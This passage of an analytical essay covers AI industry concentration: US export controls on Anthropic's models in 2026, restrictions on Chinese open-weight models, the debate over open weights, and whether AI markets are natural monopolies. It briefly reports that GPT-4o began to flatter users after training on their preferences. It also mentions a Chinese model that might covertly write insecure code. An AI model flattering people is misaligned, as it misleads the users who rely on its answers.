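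The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was the department's power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that risk reaching military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm considered both uses novel. The department appeared to be treating an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology for the first time. It was also treating access through an API as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill pending in Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which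 suggests that its sponsors thought the department didn't already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but kept the restriction on Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In return, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after almost three weeks.

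The shutdown probably didn't make anyone safer. When Anthropic gave older and weaker models the same task, all of them reproduced the exploit code, including a model from Moonshot AI, the Chinese open-weight developer. Anthropic was arguing its own case, and its comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. But if the comparison is right, the government withdrew an American model worldwide over an ability that attackers could get elsewhere.

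Outsiders disagreed about the government's motive for the order. Some saw it as further punishment for the Pentagon dispute. Dean Ball said he couldn't tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or taking national security to an extreme. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising its product as if it were a weapon.

### Why officials can stop a closed model but not a published one

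Lutnick needed to write to only one company because Anthropic controlled access to every copy of the two models. US officials have had a much harder time keeping the Chinese company DeepSeek's models out of the government's own offices. On 24 July the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, along with anything other suppliers had built on them. Each agency had to find the software on its own systems, and DHS advised them to watch their network traffic and keep more detailed logs, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. The order excluded the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and people outside government could still use the models.

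Even finding copies of a model is difficult. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), published on 20 November, compared Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress had to pay $5 billion to remove from American networks. Workers could at least locate that equipment, but someone who downloads a model can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from.

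Governments have some control over open-weight models. They can require a licence to publish the weights, put conditions on cloud companies that host them, or restrict the chips needed to run them. But once the weights are public, no government can quickly stop all use of the model. This gives officials who expect emergencies a reason to prefer closed models, even if they don't care about the labs' profits.

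### Proposals for a single national project

Some people want the state to take a direct part in building advanced AI. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He imagined the labs and cloud companies working with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the Defense Department. He argued that start-ups could not protect their model weights from Chinese spies, and that a technology with such military power belonged under a government chain of command. He also thought that a secure lead over China would give researchers time to make the systems safe.

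In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. It proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The companies would stay private, but the government would choose which ones received the money. Charles Jennings, a former head of an AI company, went further in a 2023 article for Politico and called for nationalisation, citing the government's control of nuclear technology as a precedent.

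A state project would address the complaint that private executives at the labs make decisions that belong to the public. But it would give those decisions to an institution that already controls an army and a police force. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson treat this as the main objection. Several projects can check one another, and companies that compete for customers have a reason to give outsiders access to strong models. They accept that a merger would end the race among Western labs, but warn that it might intensify the race with China. They are unsure whether a single project would be more secure, since it could afford better protection but would also be a more attractive target. On balance, they tentatively oppose a single project.

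The events of June support them on one point. Anthropic could dispute the government's reasoning because it could run the same test on its competitors' models, and its customers could use those models while they waited. With only one project, nobody outside it could have made the comparison, and an order to stop would have left users without a similarly capable model.

### Countries that depend on American models

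The British government spent the weekend after the directive lobbying for an exemption. Washington reportedly answered that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. At a G7 summit lunch that month with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

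A House of Commons committee warned on 7 July that foreign powers could cut British scientists off from key technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026), and asked ministers for an overall plan. By then the problem involved more than one lab. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* notes that the committee also cited limits on access to OpenAI's latest models. In August the Cabinet Office told the business department to assess urgently how losing frontier models would harm British consumers and companies. The Financial Times, cited in Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), expected the review to take a matter of weeks.

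Some of the disadvantages were already apparent. The law firm CMS cites a Reuters report that many large British banks were still waiting for Mythos after American institutions had received it. These banks had to defend themselves against attackers without a tool their American competitors could use.

A paper publicised by the University of Surrey recommends that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments, because a contract with a company does not protect Britain if that company's government intervenes. The refusal in June suggests that such a guarantee would be hard to get and might not hold in an emergency. Downloaded weights keep working whatever the US government decides, so middle-sized countries have a reason to support open models even if they have no AI industry of their own. This also strengthens the case for the shared model that Garicano and Saa-Requejo proposed.

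But open weights don't make a country fully independent. The strongest ones are Chinese, so a country that relies on them needs Chinese companies to keep publishing. It also needs chips to run the models, and may need American permission to get them. Under a US rule of November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

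### The American debate over Chinese open-weight models

US officials had been considering restrictions on Chinese models since 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several plans. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese labs to its Entity List, which restricts dealings with named foreign organisations. Other officials discussed a public security warning, and an order that would have made American companies hosting Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all these plans. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing.

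The idea returned on 16 July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 at a much lower price than comparable American models. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, defended open models and ordinary distillation, but condemned covert, industrial-scale distillation and accused Moonshot of using it to copy Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for companies that did this, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Moonshot attributes K3's improvements to changes in the model's architecture.

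Bessent, Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were privately discussing stronger measures. The New York Times reported that these included barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models. According to its report, which The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises, OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals and cited national security. This is compatible with Amodei's statement that Anthropic never sought a ban on open weights, because the restrictions may have been the limits on chips and distillation that he openly supports. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two labs would lock in their market position, and they lobbied against the measures. They also had a commercial interest, since open models bring business to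 chipmakers and cloud companies. The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive.

On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that some Chinese companies would almost certainly be added to the Entity List. As of mid-October, the government had listed none over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou Zhou, 2026). A listing might also achieve less than the threat implies. Z.ai is already on the list, yet the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have both used its models, as Just Security notes.

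As of early December 2026, the United States has no general ban on Chinese open-weight models, and American companies can download and run them. The government has instead discouraged their use and limited it in its own offices. In September three security agencies accused six Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). DHS made its DeepSeek order public in October. The two House committees now want to ban all Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, as Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports. They also want a national programme to build American open-weight models. Both chairmen are Republicans, and Democrats will take control of Congress in January, so these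 proposals may change or lapse.

Governments can push companies away from Chinese models without banning them. Ball, who by July was a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that officials would create just enough legal risk to make banks and other regulated companies avoid Chinese models. Cursor, which had built one of its own models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

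The November chip rule may do more to reduce the supply of open models than any of this. It requires a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the data centre will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Moonshot rents much of its computing abroad, and one person familiar with its operations told Reuters that its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to mid-2027 and that major releases could come a year or more apart instead of six months. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is also late, partly because American labs have become better at blocking distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. These forecasts come from anonymous sources, and Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in late November. But if the delays last, American companies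 will have fewer strong open models to choose from, even though their government has not banned any.

### China's draft export controls

China's government may itself restrict the supply. On 16 October its ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the thresholds for models, which include 10²⁶ computing operations, two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters (Just Security, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, 2026), is above the parameter threshold, while GLM-5.4, with 750 billion, is below it.

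Under the Chinese draft, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. This is nearly the reverse of the American directive, which cut foreigners off from that kind of access. Chinese companies could keep selling tokens abroad, but the state would decide who received the technology that produces them.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export rules exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. People who have downloaded Kimi K3 can therefore keep using it. They can be less sure of getting Kimi K4, because officials can delay or refuse even a simplified licence. The public consultation ran until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, which ChinaTalk's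 *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets as a way for officials to gather data before deciding what to license. ChinaTalk also credits openness with winning Chinese developers trust and users around the world, so strict licensing would reduce the influence China has gained.

### Departments that want different things

Government officials want different things from the AI market because they have different jobs. Security officials want to be able to stop a dangerous model. A competition authority wants customers to be able to switch suppliers, and an industry ministry may want one domestic company large enough to succeed abroad.

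In Britain, the AI Security Institute benefits from closed labs, and Anthropic worked with it to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. But the business department has to deal with the harm to British companies when they lose access to the same model. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", while two of its ministries are drafting rules that could hold back the strongest open models.

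American departments have disagreed in public. In March the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a danger to its supply chain, and in June the Commerce Department considered Anthropic's models too valuable for foreigners to use. Commerce also issued the November chip rule, but said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. A few days earlier, Bessent had complained that Commerce was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, and said he understood both sides.

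## The case for open development

Supporters of open development want people to be able to run, study and change advanced models without the developer's continuing permission. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), DeepLearning.AI founder Andrew Ng treated the hidden limits on Fable 5 and the US government's June directive as two examples of one problem. He wrote that both were pushing businesses and governments to look for AI that nobody else could cut off.

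### What customers and researchers gain

The most practical argument is that customers should be able to leave a supplier. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) compares closed AI services to tractors that farmers own but whose software the manufacturer controls. Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, thinks downloadable weights are only part of the answer, because much of the power now lies in the software harness around the model. A law firm might find a free model as good as the one it pays for, yet stay because its supplier keeps three years of case notes in a format no other system can read. Krikorian advises developers to store such records in portable formats and to keep an open model ready, even if they mostly rely on a closed one.

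Customers who can switch to another provider are able to bargain over price. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) reports that Michele Catasta, president of the coding platform Replit, said Chinese open models could "apply some price pressure". In July, Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 cost $50 (Fortune, 2026).

Open weights can also keep data private. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patient records to an AI lab. Fable 5 came with a mandatory 30-day data retention policy, and Ng lists this among the sudden changes that made developers nervous about relying on one supplier. Closed labs use retained data to spot attackers, but keeping it also exposes innocent customers. A company that rents an open model from a cloud provider gains less privacy, because it still has to trust the provider.

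Researchers with only API access to a model can send it questions and read the answers. With the weights, they can also examine its internal calculations, retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive, and repeat another team's experiment on exactly the same model. The developer can't cut them off if it dislikes their results. But most open-weight developers don't publish their complete training code or full details of their data, as Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) points out. Researchers may therefore find a dangerous behaviour without being able to trace its cause.

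Countries that lost access to Fable 5 in June have their own reasons to want a model they can keep. Ng compares their position with two earlier supply disputes. China's chip industry progressed slowly for decades, then sped up once the United States restricted its access to foreign chips. The United States looked harder for other sources of rare-earth minerals after China threatened its supply. Ng expects the June directive to increase investment in open models in the same way, though he doesn't know how successful those efforts will be.

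### The July letter to Washington

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July and signed by Nvidia and 24 other companies, put several of these arguments to American policymakers. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 eight days earlier. Four days before the letter, reports emerged that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). The letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X.

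The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own. They expect more competition among model developers and among companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. They accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed systems creates "single points of failure". In his reply, Amodei thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders.

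The signatories asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute, to invest in shared datasets, tools and tests, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation as a widely used technique and asked for targeted legal measures against unlawful copying. They didn't explain when distillation becomes unlawful copying, which American labs and their Chinese competitors were arguing about. The letter also doesn't commit any signatory to publishing a model.

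The list of signatories grew quickly. The version Nvidia published on 24 July has 25 names, and Business Insider had confirmed 32 by that evening, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). Krikorian, writing on 31 July, gave the number as 35, probably from an early version of the list. Willison (2026) put it at 235 on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*, and Truthout reports more than 270 by 3 August.

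Google signed on Saturday 25 July. News Anyway lists OpenAI among Friday's signatories, but Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that it signed over the weekend. Amazon had not signed as of 27 July, according to Benzinga (2026), but had by 2 August. Anthropic did not sign.

### Konwinski's research commons

A month before the letter, Konwinski made a case for openness that started from the dangers of AI. He accepts that advanced systems could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he rejects the conclusion that a few companies should therefore control access, because he sees concentration of power as a danger too. He warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do leading work only if a few private companies allow it.

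Konwinski thinks this would make AI less safe. He argues that safety in medicine and aviation improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. If AI could threaten humanity, more of the best researchers should be studying it, including people who don't work for the companies that sell it.

Konwinski's historical example is the internet. Telecom and computing companies had strong reasons to build a closed network, but Vint Cerf helped develop protocols that let different networks communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. The example supports Konwinski's view that openness depends on people's choices. But a new website can use those protocols at almost no cost, while training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars by Konwinski's own estimate.

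Konwinski therefore proposes a research commons, an institution where scientists from universities and industry would share frontier-scale compute, leading models and operational support. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He doesn't expect it to match the largest labs' budgets, but he hopes that having less money would push researchers towards new model designs, alignment techniques and tests that the labs overlook. Hiring would be difficult. The labs pay more than ten times what universities do, up from two or three times a decade ago, according to the newsletter Sources. Konwinski's non-profit, the Laude Institute, has made a start on a much smaller scale, with grants to 15 research teams.

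The essay gives no budget and doesn't explain who would govern the commons. Governance matters because a commons that reached the frontier would face the same decision as Anthropic if its model could help someone make a pathogen. A public institution could make that decision more openly, but it would still decide what everyone else may use.

### Sacks's fear of corporate and state power

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote in a 2025 post that the most likely AI dystopia was "a marriage of corporate and state power" used for censorship and control (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). He thinks this would be harder with several strong companies than in a concentrated industry. If there is only one supplier, a government that wants to control what AI tells people needs only that company's cooperation. If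 there are five, customers can move to whichever one refuses. If there are also good open-weight models, people can keep using their copies even if all five companies give in.

The administration that Sacks advises issued the June directive, which is the clearest recent example of a government using a lab's control over its model. The directive supports his general argument, whatever he thought of it.

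When Sacks told Amodei in August that frontier AI was too powerful to centralise, he based his account of how centralisation happens on the economist George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture (高, 2026, *分散还是集中？*). According to the theory, an industry has a lot to gain from favourable rules and can pay people to pursue them, while each member of the public has too little at stake to organise against them. Sacks argued that Anthropic fits this pattern because it has hired former Biden administration officials and built a network of allied organisations. He called the proposed testing regime a "DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues, and predicted that it would slow American companies but not Chinese ones.

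Amodei answers that Anthropic supports rules favouring smaller competitors, such as California's SB 53, which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. An exemption like this protects most start-ups, but not a company of Meta's size that wants to publish a frontier model. Kahn objects to Sacks's assumption that regulation must reduce competition to a few firms, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and has more than 3,000 of them.

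In September, Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI already had "a duopoly on frontier intelligence", according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). If he is right, his warning is more urgent, but his remedy of avoiding a federal licensing system may not be enough to restore competition, because the two companies reached that position without such a system to protect them.

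### Who profits from cheap models

Huang is open about Nvidia's interest. "Free AI should be great for chips," he said in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). People use models and chips together, so when one becomes cheaper they tend to buy more of the other. Suppose a company spends $1,000 a month on output tokens. If a closed lab charges $40 per million tokens and spends $20 of that on inference, the company gets 25 million tokens and $500 goes to computing. If competition from open models cuts the price to $22 and inference still costs $20, the company gets about 45 million tokens and about $909 goes to computing. Nvidia's gain would be smaller if the lab had planned to spend its margin on chips for training.

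Nvidia's shares fell in July after the release of Kimi K3, partly because investors feared that cheaper and more efficient models might need fewer data centres. Huang thinks they misunderstood, as he believes they did when DeepSeek caused a similar fall in January 2025.

Nvidia also gains from having many customers instead of a few. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic want to depend less on Nvidia. A hospital or a small cloud company that runs an open model can't design a chip, so it has to buy or rent one. Cloud companies charge for computing whichever model their customers run. Microsoft, for example, sells closed models and hosts open ones on Azure, as The State of AI notes. A good open model also gives Microsoft an alternative when it negotiates with the closed labs.

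Google's and OpenAI's signatures are harder to explain because both companies sell closed models. They gave up little by signing, since they could keep their best weights private. Google also has a cloud business that gains from cheap models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared officials would start to dictate which models companies could offer. It had worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, soon after the directive against Anthropic. The New York Times reported that OpenAI was also pressing for restrictions on Chinese rivals. A company can support open weights in general while opposing particular competitors, so its signature is weak evidence of what it would do if open models threatened its income.

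Konwinski has interests too. He co-founded the search company Perplexity, one of the letter's first signatories, and a venture capital firm that invests in early-stage start-ups, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Many academics need open models for their work. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) calls them a lifeline for academic research, including his own at Cornell, and discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind. He sees self-interest on all sides of the debate, but thinks that a variety of models could limit concentrated power and that models running on people's own devices could protect their privacy.

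These interests are a good reason to doubt claims that depend on the speaker's word, but they don't refute an argument that others can check. Anyone can confirm that a downloaded model keeps running after its developer stops offering it. The signatories' claim that openness may be one of the best routes to AI safety is much harder to check, and companies that profit from openness will tend to pick examples that support it. The number of signatories adds little, because 270 companies that want cheaper models are not independent judges of safety. Customers are in a slightly different position. Replit has a commercial interest in paying less, but the prices that customers pay are also one of the things at issue.

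### Attackers, rival states and compute

Open models help attackers as well as defenders, and the hacking abilities of GLM-5.3 show that the concern about attackers is real. Krikorian replies that a closed lab can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. He overstates the point, because closed labs do catch and remove some attackers, and more attackers would have to use closed services if no good open model existed. His reply is a stronger argument against an American ban, which Amodei also opposes, because most developers of frontier-class open weights are outside US jurisdiction.

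Huang argues that a world with only one model would have a "single point of attack". But several closed models would also avoid that problem, and thousands of copies of one open model may share the same flaw.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* proposes permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Regulators would have to weigh proven risks against the benefits. This works well when they can correct a mistake, but nobody can recall published weights, and the best proof of danger may be an attack that has already happened. Amodei also wants to base the decision on evidence, from tests run before release. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who must prove what, and whether a worrying test result is enough to stop publication.

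American critics also worry that openness serves China. An opinion article in The Hill warns that China may be using open technology to make other countries depend on its talent, capital and industry. Artzi adds that outsiders can't easily tell how far the Chinese state subsidises or directs these companies. Huang replies that businesses can customise a Chinese model and run it in a "sandbox", an isolated system that controls what the model can reach. A sandbox should stop the model from sending data to Beijing, but it wouldn't reveal whether the model had learned to write insecure code in certain situations. The signatories respond that the United States should build a strong open ecosystem of its own. Other countries would then have a choice of open models, and restricting American open weights would make that harder to achieve.

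The strongest objection to claims that openness will spread power concerns compute. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he was more worried about centralisation than about the specific risks others discuss, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Goodman (2026) replies in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that Zuckerberg's promise of superintelligence for everyone will fail if Meta and a few other companies monopolise compute. Truthout makes a similar point about the letter, whose signatories include Nvidia and the three leading cloud companies.

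Free weights can still be expensive to use. Even at four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, about as much as 18 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Most users would have to rent those chips, but they could choose among several hosts, whereas a closed lab decides who may sell its model. Smaller open models need far less memory, and Krikorian notes that many run on a laptop.

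Training is a bigger obstacle. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, the blogger pgasawa points out that calling for open weights on social media doesn't create them. Artzi says traditional open-source software depends mainly on programmers' time, while a new AI model also needs expensive hardware and energy. If open developers rely on distillation, closed labs pay part of that cost. Some open developers depend on a chipmaker's support instead. Noah Smith, a researcher at the non-profit institute Ai2, said "we can't build the models without compute" when Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation agreed to support the institute's work.

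## Whether AI tends towards monopoly

Training costs keep most open developers away from the frontier, and could also drive out closed labs until only one or two remain. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one supplier can serve it at a lower total cost than two or more. Scholars disagree about whether the market for AI models is one. Much depends on the cost of training relative to the number of tokens customers buy.

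### The cost of a second supplier

Suppose a supplier must spend $1 billion a year on training to keep its model current, and running the model costs $2 per million tokens. Customers buy a billion of these million-token units a year. If one supplier serves the whole market, training adds $1 to each unit, bringing the average cost to $3. If two suppliers split the market equally, each must still spend $1 billion on training but sells half as many units, so training adds $2 to each unit and the average cost is $4.

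If customers buy ten times as much, the average cost falls to $2.10 with one supplier and $2.20 with two. The market is still a natural monopoly in the strict sense, because a second training run always adds $1 billion to the total cost. But the second run now raises the average cost by less than 5 percent. Customers would do better with two suppliers selling at cost than with a monopolist charging 11 cents above cost.

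| Training cost per supplier | Units sold a year | Average cost, one supplier | Average cost, two suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 billion | $3.00 | $4.00 |
| $1 billion | 10 billion | $2.10 | $2.20 |
| $10 billion | 10 billion | $3.00 | $4.00 |

Rising training costs can widen the gap again. If they also grow tenfold, the averages return to $3 and $4. The market therefore moves towards monopoly when training costs grow faster than use, and away from it when use grows faster.

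Two suppliers with identical models can also undercut each other until the price falls to the $2 cost of running the model, leaving neither able to recover any of its training cost. Both can survive for long only if something keeps the price higher, such as differences between the models or a shortage of chips.

### Korinek and Vipra's case for concentration

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argue that the market tends strongly towards concentration. Training is expensive and running a model is comparatively cheap, so the cost per token falls as a supplier grows. The same model can also edit text, plan a holiday and check code, which lets a supplier spread the cost of training over many industries. They cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier training roughly tripled every year for about 15 years, and infer that as costs rise, a market of any given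 size can support fewer suppliers. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million in a licensing deal. Korinek and Vipra think rising costs were an important reason for this and for similar deals at Adept and Character.ai.

They compare AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s. Many companies entered those markets, competed fiercely and lost money for years, until one or a few survivors could earn monopoly profits. Users' reluctance to change supplier helped the survivors, and could do so again. Unlike those platforms, an AI lab with a better internal model can use it to write code and do research, and so may finish its next model sooner than its competitors. If progress doesn't become harder too quickly, the lab's lead grows with every generation. This matters more now than it did in 2024 because, as Lambert observed, the leading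 labs have turned to automating AI research.

Korinek and Vipra also worry about vertical integration, in which one company controls several layers of the supply chain. A cloud company with its own model could withhold computing power from competing labs, or promote the model through its office software. But integration can also lower prices, because customers pay one company's profit margin instead of a separate margin at each layer.

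Korinek and Vipra did not find a monopoly. Their draft of September 2023 described a market that GPT-4 dominated. A year later, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the cost per unit of output by 92 percent. This is good evidence against a monopoly in 2024 but weak evidence about later years, because platform markets look much like this in their early years. Korinek and Vipra left open whether training costs or the expected profits from training would grow faster.

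Recent figures conflict on whether AI tends towards monopoly. In the scenarios of *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), compute for frontier training grows about 2.5-fold a year while the hardware cost of each operation improves by only 10 to 25 percent, so the training bill would roughly double each year. Demand from businesses has grown faster. Menlo Ventures' annual market survey, *2026* (2026), puts their spending on deploying AI at $177 billion this year, more than four times last year's market.

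Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, however, and there are signs of a slowdown since the summer. AI spending by customers of Ramp, an American company that handles business expenses, rose only 1.65 percent in October, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). At that pace, spending would grow about 22 percent in a year. Ramp also found that the average price per million tokens had fallen 21 percent in a month, and that use was growing faster than spending. Greater use reduces the training cost per token, but a lab still has to pay for training out of its revenue or its investors' money.

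### Goldstein and Salib's objection

The philosopher Goldstein and the legal scholar Salib reject the forecast of monopoly in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). They accept that training is expensive and answering a question costs little, but point out that airlines and power plants also looked like natural monopolies and turned out not to be.

Goldstein and Salib compare the cost of training AI models with the size of the market. They use a speculative figure of $1 billion for training GPT-5, about $5 billion for running OpenAI's models and more than $13 billion for the company's 2025 revenue. On those figures, serving the same customers with two separately trained models instead of one would raise the cost from $6 billion to $7 billion, or by about a sixth. A market with that much revenue can bear the increase. But the comparison leaves out most research spending, which they give as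 a likely reason for the labs' losses. If a lab has to repeat that spending for every new model, it should count as a training cost, and a second supplier would add more than $1 billion.

Goldstein and Salib's main argument is about fast following, which means matching the best models a few months late for far less money. A model's abilities follow a power law, in which each further improvement takes many times more compute, so a follower that accepts a slightly weaker model saves most of the cost. Training methods also improve, and Goldstein and Salib cite an Epoch AI estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $125 million to match two years later.

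Goldstein and Salib's example is GPT-4, the best model of 2023, which cost more than $100 million to train. At the end of 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics replied that this figure omits the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure omits research too, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's method without paying for the research again.

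This is a strong argument that no lab can keep a monopoly over abilities that are a year or two old. It is weaker at the frontier, where customers may be paying specifically for the latest improvement.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that user data no longer gives large suppliers much of an advantage. Until late 2024, labs improved their models mostly by training them on more human text. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Progress then depends on engineers who can build good practice problems and virtual environments, and a lab with few users can hire them too. Training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found when GPT-4o began to flatter people. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data might matter again for work that a model can't practise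 in a virtual environment, such as an electrician's.

Finally, Goldstein and Salib doubt that a little market power would be bad. They cite Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, for the idea that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to need new products but can still profit from them. In the invented example, suppliers that had to sell at $2 would never recover their training costs, while a lab that could charge more until followers caught up would have a reason to train its next model. Goldstein and Salib think that today's market, with about four companies at the frontier and others close behind, may be near the best level of concentration, and they would leave it alone for now. This argument defends moderate concentration but gives no reason to expect it to last.

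### Facts and forecasts in dispute

Korinek and Vipra agree with Goldstein and Salib on more than their papers' titles suggest. All four describe fierce competition and regard user data as a secondary source of improvement. They still differ, partly because Korinek and Vipra wrote before the release of DeepSeek V3 and the spread of reasoning models.

They do differ over whether a model six months behind the frontier competes with the best one. Korinek and Vipra focus mostly on the cost of reaching the frontier, whereas Goldstein and Salib count those behind it as part of the market. This is a factual question, and the answer probably varies by customer. A company that wants summaries of its emails can use last year's model, but a bank that needs to find flaws in its software before attackers do may want the newest one.

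Their forecasts differ more. Goldstein and Salib think fast following will probably continue indefinitely. Korinek and Vipra think a lab could use its own models to pull away, and the argument about fast following does not rule this out. If the leader's progress speeds up, a follower that stays six months behind falls further behind in ability. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, consider such a sudden break highly implausible and expect the frontier to stay competitive. Goldstein and Salib also confine their analysis to models and set aside vertical integration, so they do not answer that part of Korinek and Vipra's case.

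### A model of data feedback

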